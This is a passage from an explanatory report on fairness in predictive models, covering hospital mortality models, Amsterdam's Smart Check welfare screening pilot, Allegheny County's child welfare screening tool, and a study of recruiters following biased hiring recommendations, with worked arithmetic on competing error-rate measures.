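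Singh and colleagues compared false negative rates between two groups: African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, and everyone else. The false negative rate here is the share of patients who died whom the model had not flagged as high risk. The median gap was about 9 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 4.6 and 16.8 points. Which group had more of its deaths missed varied from model to model. The gaps did not vary across hospitals in the same way as accuracy or calibration, so Singh and colleagues recommend checking fairness separately.

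Part of the variation is probably chance. Deaths are rare, and one of the ten hospitals had only 74 patients from the minority groups. At the death rates typical of these hospitals, between three and seven of those patients would have died, so if the model missed one more death, its false negative rate for them would rise by at least 14 percentage points. We would expect gaps in both directions from chance as well as from distribution shift.

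Pooling hospitals by region made accuracy much more stable but did not remove the gaps in false negative rates. Singh and colleagues conclude that pooling does not solve the problem. The median gap did fall to 4 points, though some of that drop may be because larger samples have less noise.

They also tried to predict transfer from the data alone, by measuring how much each pair of hospitals differed. The size of the difference correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy. This seems plausible, since the effect on the model depends on how the hospitals differ as well as how much.

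Retraining at the new site may not fully remove disparities either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports on a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. Disparities grew when researchers applied it to American veterans, who had a higher rate of prolonged use, and some persisted after retraining.

### Demographic encoding as a predictor

A model trained only to find disease also learns to represent a patient's age, sex and race. Yang and colleagues measured this demographic encoding by freezing each trained model and training a small classifier to predict the patient's group from the model's internal representation. This intrinsic measure requires only data from the training hospital.

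In Boston, models that encoded more demographic information had larger fairness gaps. The five reported correlations range from 0.59, for sex when predicting a collapsed lung, to 0.82, for age when predicting "No Finding", so encoding explained between 35% and 67% of the variation in the gap.

They then tested eight rules for choosing a model using Boston data alone, among models with an AUROC close to the best. They compared each choice with the fairest model at the outside site, which a developer could identify only with data from that site. This gave 42 comparisons, each for one outside dataset, task and patient grouping. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to a smaller average gap at the outside sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston.

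The paper reports the advantage only as a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³, which is too small for the test it used to produce from 42 comparisons per rule. The paper apparently applied the test to 1,000 random resamples of the comparisons, and drawing more resamples makes the p-value smaller without adding evidence. If so, the p-value implies that the encoding rule gave the lower average in about 76% of random pairs of resamples, where 50% would mean no difference. With a second way of measuring encoding, the figure is about 59%. This is a useful advantage on average, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit at any one hospital.

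The advantage may arise because a model can use age or race as a shortcut. If older patients in Boston more often have an enlarged heart, a model can raise its score for that condition in anyone who looks old. This works less well where age and disease are linked differently. A small fairness gap in Boston may mean only that the effects of the model's shortcuts happen to cancel out there. A model that encodes less about age and race has less information to use for such shortcuts.

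### Limits of removing demographic information

Jones and Glocker found that removing demographic information helps only with some kinds of image. They trained models on data with a known bias and tested them on data without it. Models can predict a patient's age, race or sex from chest X-rays with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. In datasets where prediction was this accurate, removing the information improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group and left it about the same for the other. Where prediction was poor, as with sex in photographs of the retina (AUROC 0.64), removal made results much worse for both groups. Yang and colleagues' rule may therefore work better for X-rays than for other medical images.

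Two studies from 2026 removed demographic information from pretrained image models and then trained small classifiers on what remained. Their results appear to conflict.

| | Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stanford | Boston |
| Fairness measure | Gap in the share of ill patients called healthy | Gap in AUROC |
| Age | Gap for patients under 40 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points in one model and from 13.6 to 10.1 in another | Removing age and two heart conditions did not narrow the gap |
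| Race | Gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points in one model, which could be chance, and barely changed in the other | Removing race and related heart conditions did not narrow the gap |

The difference for age may come from the fairness measures. Suppose a model adds the same amount to the "healthy" score of everyone under 40. The order of their scores stays the same, so the AUROC for young patients doesn't change, but more of the ill ones score above the cut-off and are classified as healthy. Removing information about age can correct this error without changing the AUROC gap.

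Kim and colleagues also show that a model can encode a characteristic without relying on it much. A simple classifier could predict sex from the models' representations with an AUROC of 0.94, yet removing this information lowered the AUROC for diagnosis by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.77), but removing information about it lowered the AUROC for diagnosis by 0.018. Of the nine models, one of the two that depended most on race had the smallest racial gap. The method removed only the information that a linear classifier can use, and a more flexible classifier could still identify sex and race with high accuracy.

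Each study trained and tested its classifiers on images from the same source, so neither tested whether low encoding predicts fairness at a new hospital. Askari and Golnari repeated their measurements on a Bethesda dataset, without removing anything, and found small gaps that followed a different pattern.

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) also describe a mathematical limit. A model whose representation contains no information about sex must flag the same share of women and men. If the disease is more common in one sex, these equal selection rates produce gaps in the error rates, as in the invented lending example, even when the model ranks patients perfectly.

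Parikh and colleagues saw this on a non-medical dataset, where nearly complete removal widened the error-rate gap from 5 to 31 points. On the Stanford X-rays, no method removed all the information about sex. The AUROC for predicting sex from the representation fell from 0.98 to just over 0.6, and the gap shrank from 10 to 5 points for fluid in the lungs and from 9 to 5 for an enlarged heart. Moderate removal can therefore narrow the gap, even though complete removal would widen it.

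They got better results by training the models to represent women and men with the disease similarly, and likewise women and men without it, while allowing the two sexes to differ overall. This cut the gaps to 2 points and 1 point with almost no loss of AUROC, although calibration between the sexes worsened. They also prove that the similarity within each disease status survives a change in prevalence, provided that the images of ill and healthy patients in each group stay the same. The overall encoding of sex can change, because it depends on how common the disease is in each group. The same model can therefore appear to encode more about sex at one hospital than at another.

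## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: the bias test and the live pilot

The bias in Amsterdam's welfare screening model changed direction between testing and live use, even though the same city built and used the model. In a test on past applications, the model wrongly flagged men more often than women, and foreign nationals more often than Dutch nationals. The city corrected the nationality gap and began a live pilot, in which the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreign nationals.

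Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of its model and ran their tests on the city's own data. Outsiders can rarely follow a public system this closely. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the systems governments use in employment and welfare.

### Purpose, features and training data

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

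The city began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial review. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was more to protect people from debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money.

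Officials had good reason to worry about bias. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal in which nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were wrongly accused of fraud. An algorithm had drawn up risk profiles in that case. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors.

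Smart Check used 15 features, including whether the applicant had received benefits before, the sum of their assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how it arrives at a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for investigation.

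The training data were about 3,400 past investigations and had two weaknesses. First, the city admitted that its staff could interpret the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively, and they may have applied it more readily to people without Dutch nationality. Second, more than 50% of the training records had this label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice, according to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports in its methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

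### Four measures of the same flags

The first version of Smart Check was biased against foreign nationals by some measures but not by others. Lighthouse Reports published the four percentages at the bottom of this table. The counts above follow from them and show what each percentage compares. "Positive" means that the model flagged the application.

| Per 10,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
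|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigation warranted (TP) | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Flagged, investigation not warranted (FP) | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Not flagged, investigation warranted (FN) | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Not flagged, investigation not warranted (TN) | 2,261 | 3,928 |
| Selection rate = (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share = FP / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
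| False discovery rate = FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

(The counts give 39.62% for the last figure because of rounding.)

The false positive share is the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among only those applicants in the group whose applications are in order. Non-Dutch applicants did worse on both measures and on the selection rate. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly, and it was higher for Dutch applicants. An auditor who checked only the false discovery rate would have reported a bias against Dutch applicants from the same predictions.

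Adding the true positives and false negatives gives the base rate, the share of each group's applications that warranted investigation. It was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. Both rates are too far above 7% to represent ordinary applicants. They also depend on officials' judgments. If staff were too quick to label foreign nationals' applications as worth investigating, part of the difference between the groups comes from that labeling.

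### Why the measures conflict

The different base rates explain why the false discovery rate points the other way. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. With *p* for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate, FDR for the false discovery rate and FNR for the false negative rate, it is:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

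For Smart Check, this gives a false positive rate of 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Dutch applicants. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the model had the same false discovery and false negative rates in both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants.

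When more of a group's applications have errors, a flag is more often right, which lowers the false discovery rate. But fewer people in that group have applications that are in order, so a given number of wrong flags affects a larger fraction of them.

Chouldechova derived the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were accurate. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones, so if the tool had equal false discovery rates, its false positive rates, false negative rates or both had to differ between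 the groups.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for risk scores before anyone applies a cut-off. Its three fairness conditions can all hold only in special cases, and can all approximately hold only when the data are close to one of those cases. The problem also affects characteristics other than race. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, points out that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups.

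Lighthouse Reports overstates the proofs when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Suppose a model flagged 4,200 of every 10,000 applicants in each group, and a third of the flags were wrong in both. The selection rate, the false positive share and the false discovery rate would all be equal. With the base rates above, the false positive rate would still be 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, and the model would miss 53% of the non-Dutch cases that warranted investigation but only 40% of the Dutch ones. Such a model would have to be better than Smart Check at spotting errors by Dutch applicants. A developer can sometimes improve several measures together, but when base rates differ, any model that makes mistakes will leave some gap, and somebody has to decide which gap is acceptable.

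### Amsterdam's choice of measure

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Its officials reasoned that an investigation without cause harms the person investigated, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought using it would mean focusing on how efficient the flags were and neglecting the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

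The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's developers, presents the same reasoning as a series of questions borrowed from a University of Chicago toolkit. Developers decide whether to compare selection rates or errors, then whether the system assists people or punishes them. For a punitive system, such as fraud detection, they choose among the three measures of false positives by deciding whether to measure the chance of being wrongly flagged among everyone, among the people flagged, or among the innocent.

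The false positive share is also easier to calculate. The city needs to know only how many people are in each group and how many of them were wrongly flagged. For the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many unflagged people had applications that were in order, which it could learn only by investigating people it has no reason to suspect.

But even when the same share of each group is wrongly flagged, innocent people in one group can face a higher risk than those in another. If the share for non-Dutch applicants in the table fell to the Dutch level of 13.70% and the base rates stayed the same, the false positive rate would still be 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. The share is calculated over everyone in the group, including people the city had cause to investigate, so a group with many such people can meet the city's standard even if its innocent members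 face a higher risk than those in other groups.

Other people would have chosen a different measure of fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most when a screening test only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates may matter most for decisions about detention. Smart Check falls between these cases because the second look could include a home visit. *Fairness in machine learning* argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all.

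Before any comparison of errors, the handbook asks whether the developer trusts the labels. If not, it advises testing instead whether the decision would change if, for example, the person's age or gender were different. Amsterdam had admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, and all its error measures depended on them.

### The first test and the caseworkers' baseline

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

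Leaving nationality and gender out of the features therefore did not prevent bias, just as leaving race out of the hospital cost score had not. The remaining features can be related to nationality. The designers ran the test because they had expected this.

The city also measured the bias of its existing process, which developers rarely do. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreign nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern. The city needed this baseline to tell whether the model would be more biased than the existing process. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, according to Lighthouse Reports.

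### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past investigation counted in training. It increased the weight of records labelled investigation-worthy if the person had a Western nationality and reduced it if the person had a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other records.

Here is an invented example with 100 records from each group. The weights make the share of positive labels the same in both.

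| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 40 records × 1.25 = 50 | 60 records × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 60 records × 0.83 = 50 | 40 records × 1.25 = 50 |

Weighting removes the link between nationality and the label in the training data. A feature that predicts the label mainly because it correlates with nationality becomes less useful, so the model relies on it less. If the link came from unfair labels, the weights offset the unfairness on average, but they don't show which records were wrong. If it came from real differences in the applications, the weights remove those differences from the data the model learns from.

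Reweighting worked on the measure the city had chosen. The false positive share became almost equal for Western and non-Western nationals, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

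The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, did not change. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. This is to be expected because non-Dutch applicants already had the lower rate, and lowering their scores removes the most doubtful flags first, so a larger share of their remaining flags is correct.

The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap. Lighthouse Reports describes it as a gap in the false positive rate, but sometimes uses that term for the false positive share too. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children, so the analysis could not have found this side effect.

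Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about a similar problem. A model that treats migrants fairly on average may still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each added characteristic multiplies the number of subgroups and leaves fewer people in each, so no test can cover them all.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, while the Algorithm Register dates it to April through July.

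The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged people with children more often than people without, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The first model had the opposite nationality bias. The city had hoped for fewer investigations, but the number rose, and the model was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation.

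Accounts differ on what the caseworkers did during the pilot.

| Source | Role of staff |
|---|---|
| Pulitzer Center | A person reviewed each application at the same time as the model |
| Lighthouse Reports | The model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could no longer compare the two |
| Algorithm Register | Enforcement staff checked every flag before a full investigation, and other staff could still refer applications the model had not flagged |

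The difference affects how much the city can learn from the pilot. If staff independently reviewed every application, the city would have a human baseline for the same people in the same months. If they saw only the flagged cases first, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results, and any change in the applicants would distort the comparison. The planned procedure described in the register fits better with the second possibility.

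Several members of the team wanted to keep testing for perhaps another 12 months. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. Another Lighthouse Reports page, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, dates the decision to autumn 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

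### Why the bias reversed

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The possible explanations are a change in the applicants, a cut-off that was too low, chance, and inconsistent labels.

**Changed applicants.** The pilot took place more than a year after the last of the applications in the first test, so distribution shift is an obvious suspect. One simple kind of shift, however, would have pushed the gap the other way. The false positive share can be written as

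false positive share = FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose reweighting had brought the share of applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70% in both groups in the worked example, with false positive rates of 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. If the base rate then fell to 7% in both groups and the false positive rates stayed the same, the share would rise to about 32% for non-Dutch applicants and 24% for Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants would again be worse off, whereas in the pilot they were better off.

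The city's measure also has a weakness, because a change in the base rate alone can open a gap in the false positive share where none existed, even though it leaves the gap in false positive rates unchanged. For the reversal to happen, something else about the applicants must have changed, such as how many innocent Dutch applicants had features that the model treated as suspicious. That is possible, but the published results aren't enough to confirm it.

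More than half of the training records were positive, so the model's scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants. If a score of 0.56 was accurate in data where half the cases were positive, it would correspond to a chance of only about 9% among otherwise similar applications of which 7% warranted investigation. (The odds of 0.56 to 0.44 are multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93.) The real base rate is unknown, since 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but the example shows that a cut-off of 0.56 could easily produce too many investigations.

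Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The newsroom finds the reversal harder to explain this way. A different cut-off can change which group does worse if the groups' scores are spread differently, but it doesn't always. Recalculating the gaps at several cut-offs would show whether it did here.

In a pilot of 1,600 applications, a 22% relative difference between the rates at which men and women are wrongly flagged could be weak or fairly good evidence of a real gap, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose the applicants were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. A gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the relative difference would still be about 22%, but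 a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

Making more comparisons also raises the odds of finding a difference by chance. The city supplied results for eight ways of dividing applicants, by gender, nationality, parenthood and three different age limits. If the model had no bias and the eight comparisons were independent, at least one would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level about a third of the time. They overlap, so the true figure is lower. Chance is less likely to explain a reversal in both gender and nationality than in only one of them, but it can't be ruled out without the error margins.

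**Inconsistent labels.** In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as caseworkers had done. In both cases, city staff decided which flags were wrong as part of their ordinary work. In the first test, by contrast, experts re-examined the flagged applications knowing that nothing would happen to the applicants.

Investigators who find fault more readily with one group could produce this pattern even if the model treated both groups alike. For example, a model might flag 50 Dutch and 50 non-Dutch applicants from groups of equal size, with 20 of the 50 in each group having done nothing wrong. Investigators correctly clear all 20 of these Dutch applicants but only 15 of the 20 non-Dutch applicants. The records would then show that the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants a third more often, so the investigators' bias against non-Dutch applicants would look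 like a model bias against Dutch applicants.

This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why the new model flagged more people, but it would take little effort to test. The city could remove names and nationalities from closed cases, give the same cases to two investigators, and compare their conclusions. Until someone does this, it will be unclear whether a change in the measured bias comes from the model or from the investigators.

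### Limits of the published results

European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned a confusion matrix for each group. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it had to trust the city's results, but it saw no sign that anyone had altered them, and they largely agreed with internal reports.

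The city could not reproduce the split between its training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain. The overall findings were the same. The results cover one characteristic at a time, so they can't be used to answer de Zwart's question about migrant women.

### Did the staged test work?

The city arguably did what a responsible developer should. It tested the model without consequences for applicants, corrected a fault, tried it on a limited number of real applications and stopped when the results were bad. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had described the approach as finding out whether the model would work instead of assuming it must. If the city had relied on the reweighted model's test results, it would have put the model into full use believing it was fairer than its caseworkers.

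The pilot revealed what the earlier test had not detected, which is a strong argument for testing in stages. But it tested the model on people who needed money, and anyone the model wrongly flagged could face a real investigation.

The other reading is that the project should never have begun. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, told the city this in March 2022, before the first bias results. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its earlier comments had persuaded the city to drop age and some other features. De Zwart objected to judging people by the past behaviour of others, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who hadn't applied.

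These objections would apply even to a model with no gaps, so no bias test could have answered them. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who advised the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, makes the related point in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that fairness measures can show how large a difference is, but not whether there is a good reason for it. She also criticises developers who simply tell a model to equalise some figure, since there are countless ways to do that and many are unrelated to the reason for wanting equality. Amsterdam's reweighting fits this description fairly well, because it equalised one share for one characteristic without the city knowing why the share had been unequal.

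The increase in investigations was also a serious failure in itself, whatever happened to the gaps between groups. If caseworkers flag 7% of applicants and slightly more than half of those flags are wrong, they wrongly flag about 4% of all applicants. A model that flags twice as many people, with the same share of flags wrong, wrongly flags about 8%, even if it spreads its mistakes evenly across groups.

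Stopping the pilot did not end the bias, because Amsterdam returned to caseworkers who, by its own measurements, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, argues that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, and that de Zwart's concerns about hidden, overlapping biases apply to them as well. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

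## People acting on scores: child welfare workers and recruiters

Amsterdam could compare its model with its caseworkers because both made the same first check. In many other systems, a model gives a score or recommendation, and a worker who may know more about the case decides whether to follow it. The people affected experience only the final decision, and its bias depends on both the model's output and which recommendations workers override.

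### How overrides change a gap

In an invented example, a tool recommends investigating 60 of 100 families in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. Workers make 30 overrides, each of which either drops a family the tool recommended investigating or adds one it did not.

| Overrides | Group A investigated | Group B investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| At the same rates in both groups | 60 − 9 + 6 = 57 | 40 − 6 + 9 = 43 | 14 |
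| Mostly dropping A and adding B | 60 − 12 + 3 = 51 | 40 − 3 + 12 = 49 | 2 |
| Mostly adding A and dropping B | 60 − 3 + 12 = 69 | 40 − 12 + 3 = 31 | 38 |

The same scores and the same number of overrides can almost close the gap or nearly double it. In the second row, workers drop 15% of the recommended families and add 15% of the others in both groups. The gap shrinks anyway, because group A has more families to drop and fewer to add. Whenever the rates are the same in both groups:

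final gap = tool's gap × (1 − share dropped − share added)

A smaller gap after human review is weak evidence that the reviewers found the tool's mistakes, because workers who ignored the tool and tossed a coin would eliminate the gap.

### Child neglect reports in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires county staff to investigate reports of child abuse, but staff decide whether to investigate reports of neglect. The tool scores each child's risk from 1 to 20 using county records, such as earlier child welfare cases and parents' criminal history. Its first version predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did.

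A caseworker gathers information and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then sees the score and decides whether to investigate. The highest scores trigger an investigation by default, but supervisors overrode that default for 21% of the children with those scores.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, assuming that every child who scored 15 or more would have been investigated. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the share of children investigated.

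| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) | Gap in the original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9.0 |

The tool alone would have produced a gap more than twice as large as the workers' gap. The size of the tool's gap depends on the cut-off score. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 partly because it led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered, but in the corrected data it would have led to investigations of 59% of these children, compared with the workers' 47%. In the original data, though, the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off the team tried.

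The correction reversed another finding. The tool alone was originally more accurate than the workers (51.0% against 46.5%), but slightly less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is better. Accuracy here means predicting new reports and foster care, which many of the workers they interviewed considered poor proxies for abuse or neglect.

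### What the workers said they did

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in 2021. Nine said the tool gave scores that were too high to families with a long record of contact with public services and too low to families without one. One caseworker expected a high score for a family that had used behavioural health services more than 50 times. The score was 20, the maximum, but the caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody. Others complained that the allegation itself did not affect the score.

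Five caseworkers also tried to account for racial bias in who gets reported. Most staff did not describe reducing the racial gap as a goal, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

These accounts suggest that workers corrected scores that were unfair to Black families. The pattern of overrides doesn't show this, however. In the original data, workers dropped 31% of the Black children and 35% of the White children whom the tool would have investigated. They added 45% of the Black children and 40% of the White children whom it would not. (These rates follow from the paper's totals. The paper itself prints 29.5% as the share of all White children whom workers added, apparently a mistake for 19.5%.)

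If workers had overridden the tool at the same average rates for both groups, dropping 33% and adding 42%, the gap would have been about 5 points by the formula above, rather than the actual 9. So the gap shrank because workers disagreed with the tool so often, even though their overrides were slightly less favourable to Black families than equal rates would have been. Workers may still have treated similar families alike, because Black children more often had the very highest scores, which supervisors were less likely to override. Workers may well have corrected individual scores for the reasons they gave, but the smaller overall gap is not evidence that they did.

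### Did the tool itself narrow the gap?

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never intended the tool to be used without people. They instead used 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 to study how decisions changed when workers got the tool.

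Before the county adopted the tool, it investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving White children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. The gap in how often children were removed from home within three months also fell, by 1.7 to 1.9 points depending on the method. The effect on investigations was largest among reports with the highest scores, where the gap narrowed by 6 points, or about two-thirds.

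The tool could narrow the gap in workers' decisions even though its own gap was larger, because the two gaps have different sources. The tool's gap comes from giving Black children higher scores on average. Among children who all had high scores, workers had been investigating Black children about 9 percentage points more often than White children. The default pushed both groups towards investigation and gave workers less opportunity to treat them differently.

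This evidence also has weaknesses. The county started using the tool for everyone at once, so other changes in the same period could have affected the gap. Year by year, the overall gap fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then grew again, although the improvement among the highest scores lasted. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures, which cover a shorter period and count children instead of reports, show a fall of only 0.7 points. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and still work with the county.

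A randomised experiment in another child protection agency avoids the timing problem. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report that giving workers access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. They suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Only about 4% of the children in contact with that agency were Black, so the result may not apply to a place like Allegheny County, where half the reports involve a Black child.

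### Choosing applicants with biased recommendations

People choosing job applicants overrode recommendations much less often. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform and obtained usable data from 528. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and other people had rated the four work histories as about equally good. The fifth applicant was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose.

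Each participant did this four times, first without recommendations and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones. The recommendations were simulated, but Wilson and colleagues based the moderate level on how often three real language models favored White applicants. They discarded rounds with errors and rounds in which a participant chose the unqualified applicant, leaving 1,526 rounds covering 16 occupations.

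With four qualified applicants and three places, participants had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The table covers the better-paid occupations. Its last column shows the gap in selection rates, which is positive when White applicants were selected at a higher rate.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Participants who chose more White applicants | Selection gap (points) |
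|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% | −1 |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | −1 |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% | 25 |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% | 40 |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% | −25 |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% | −41 |

Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants showed almost no preference. With moderately biased recommendations, they reproduced the bias almost exactly. With severely biased ones, each White applicant got an interview about 95% of the time on average, and each applicant from the other group about 55%. The 90% figure for severe bias is not White applicants' share of the interview places, because even a participant who chose both White applicants had to choose someone from the other group.

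In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said that "people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the biases were obvious. But participants usually followed even the severely biased recommendations, which favoured only one group. Scepticism gave limited protection, since for the better-paid jobs, people who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 points less likely to favour White applicants when the advice severely favoured the other group.

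Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status made less stereotyped choices, by up to 13 points. This result is tentative because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates how closely a recruiter would follow such advice. When applicants are equally good, a participant loses nothing by following a recommendation and, with four minutes, has little reason to reject it. Participants also didn't have to work with the person they chose or explain the decision. Still, many employers rely on human review to catch the biases that models show when they choose applicants alone, and human review caught very little of that bias in this experiment.

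### Bail decisions in Kentucky

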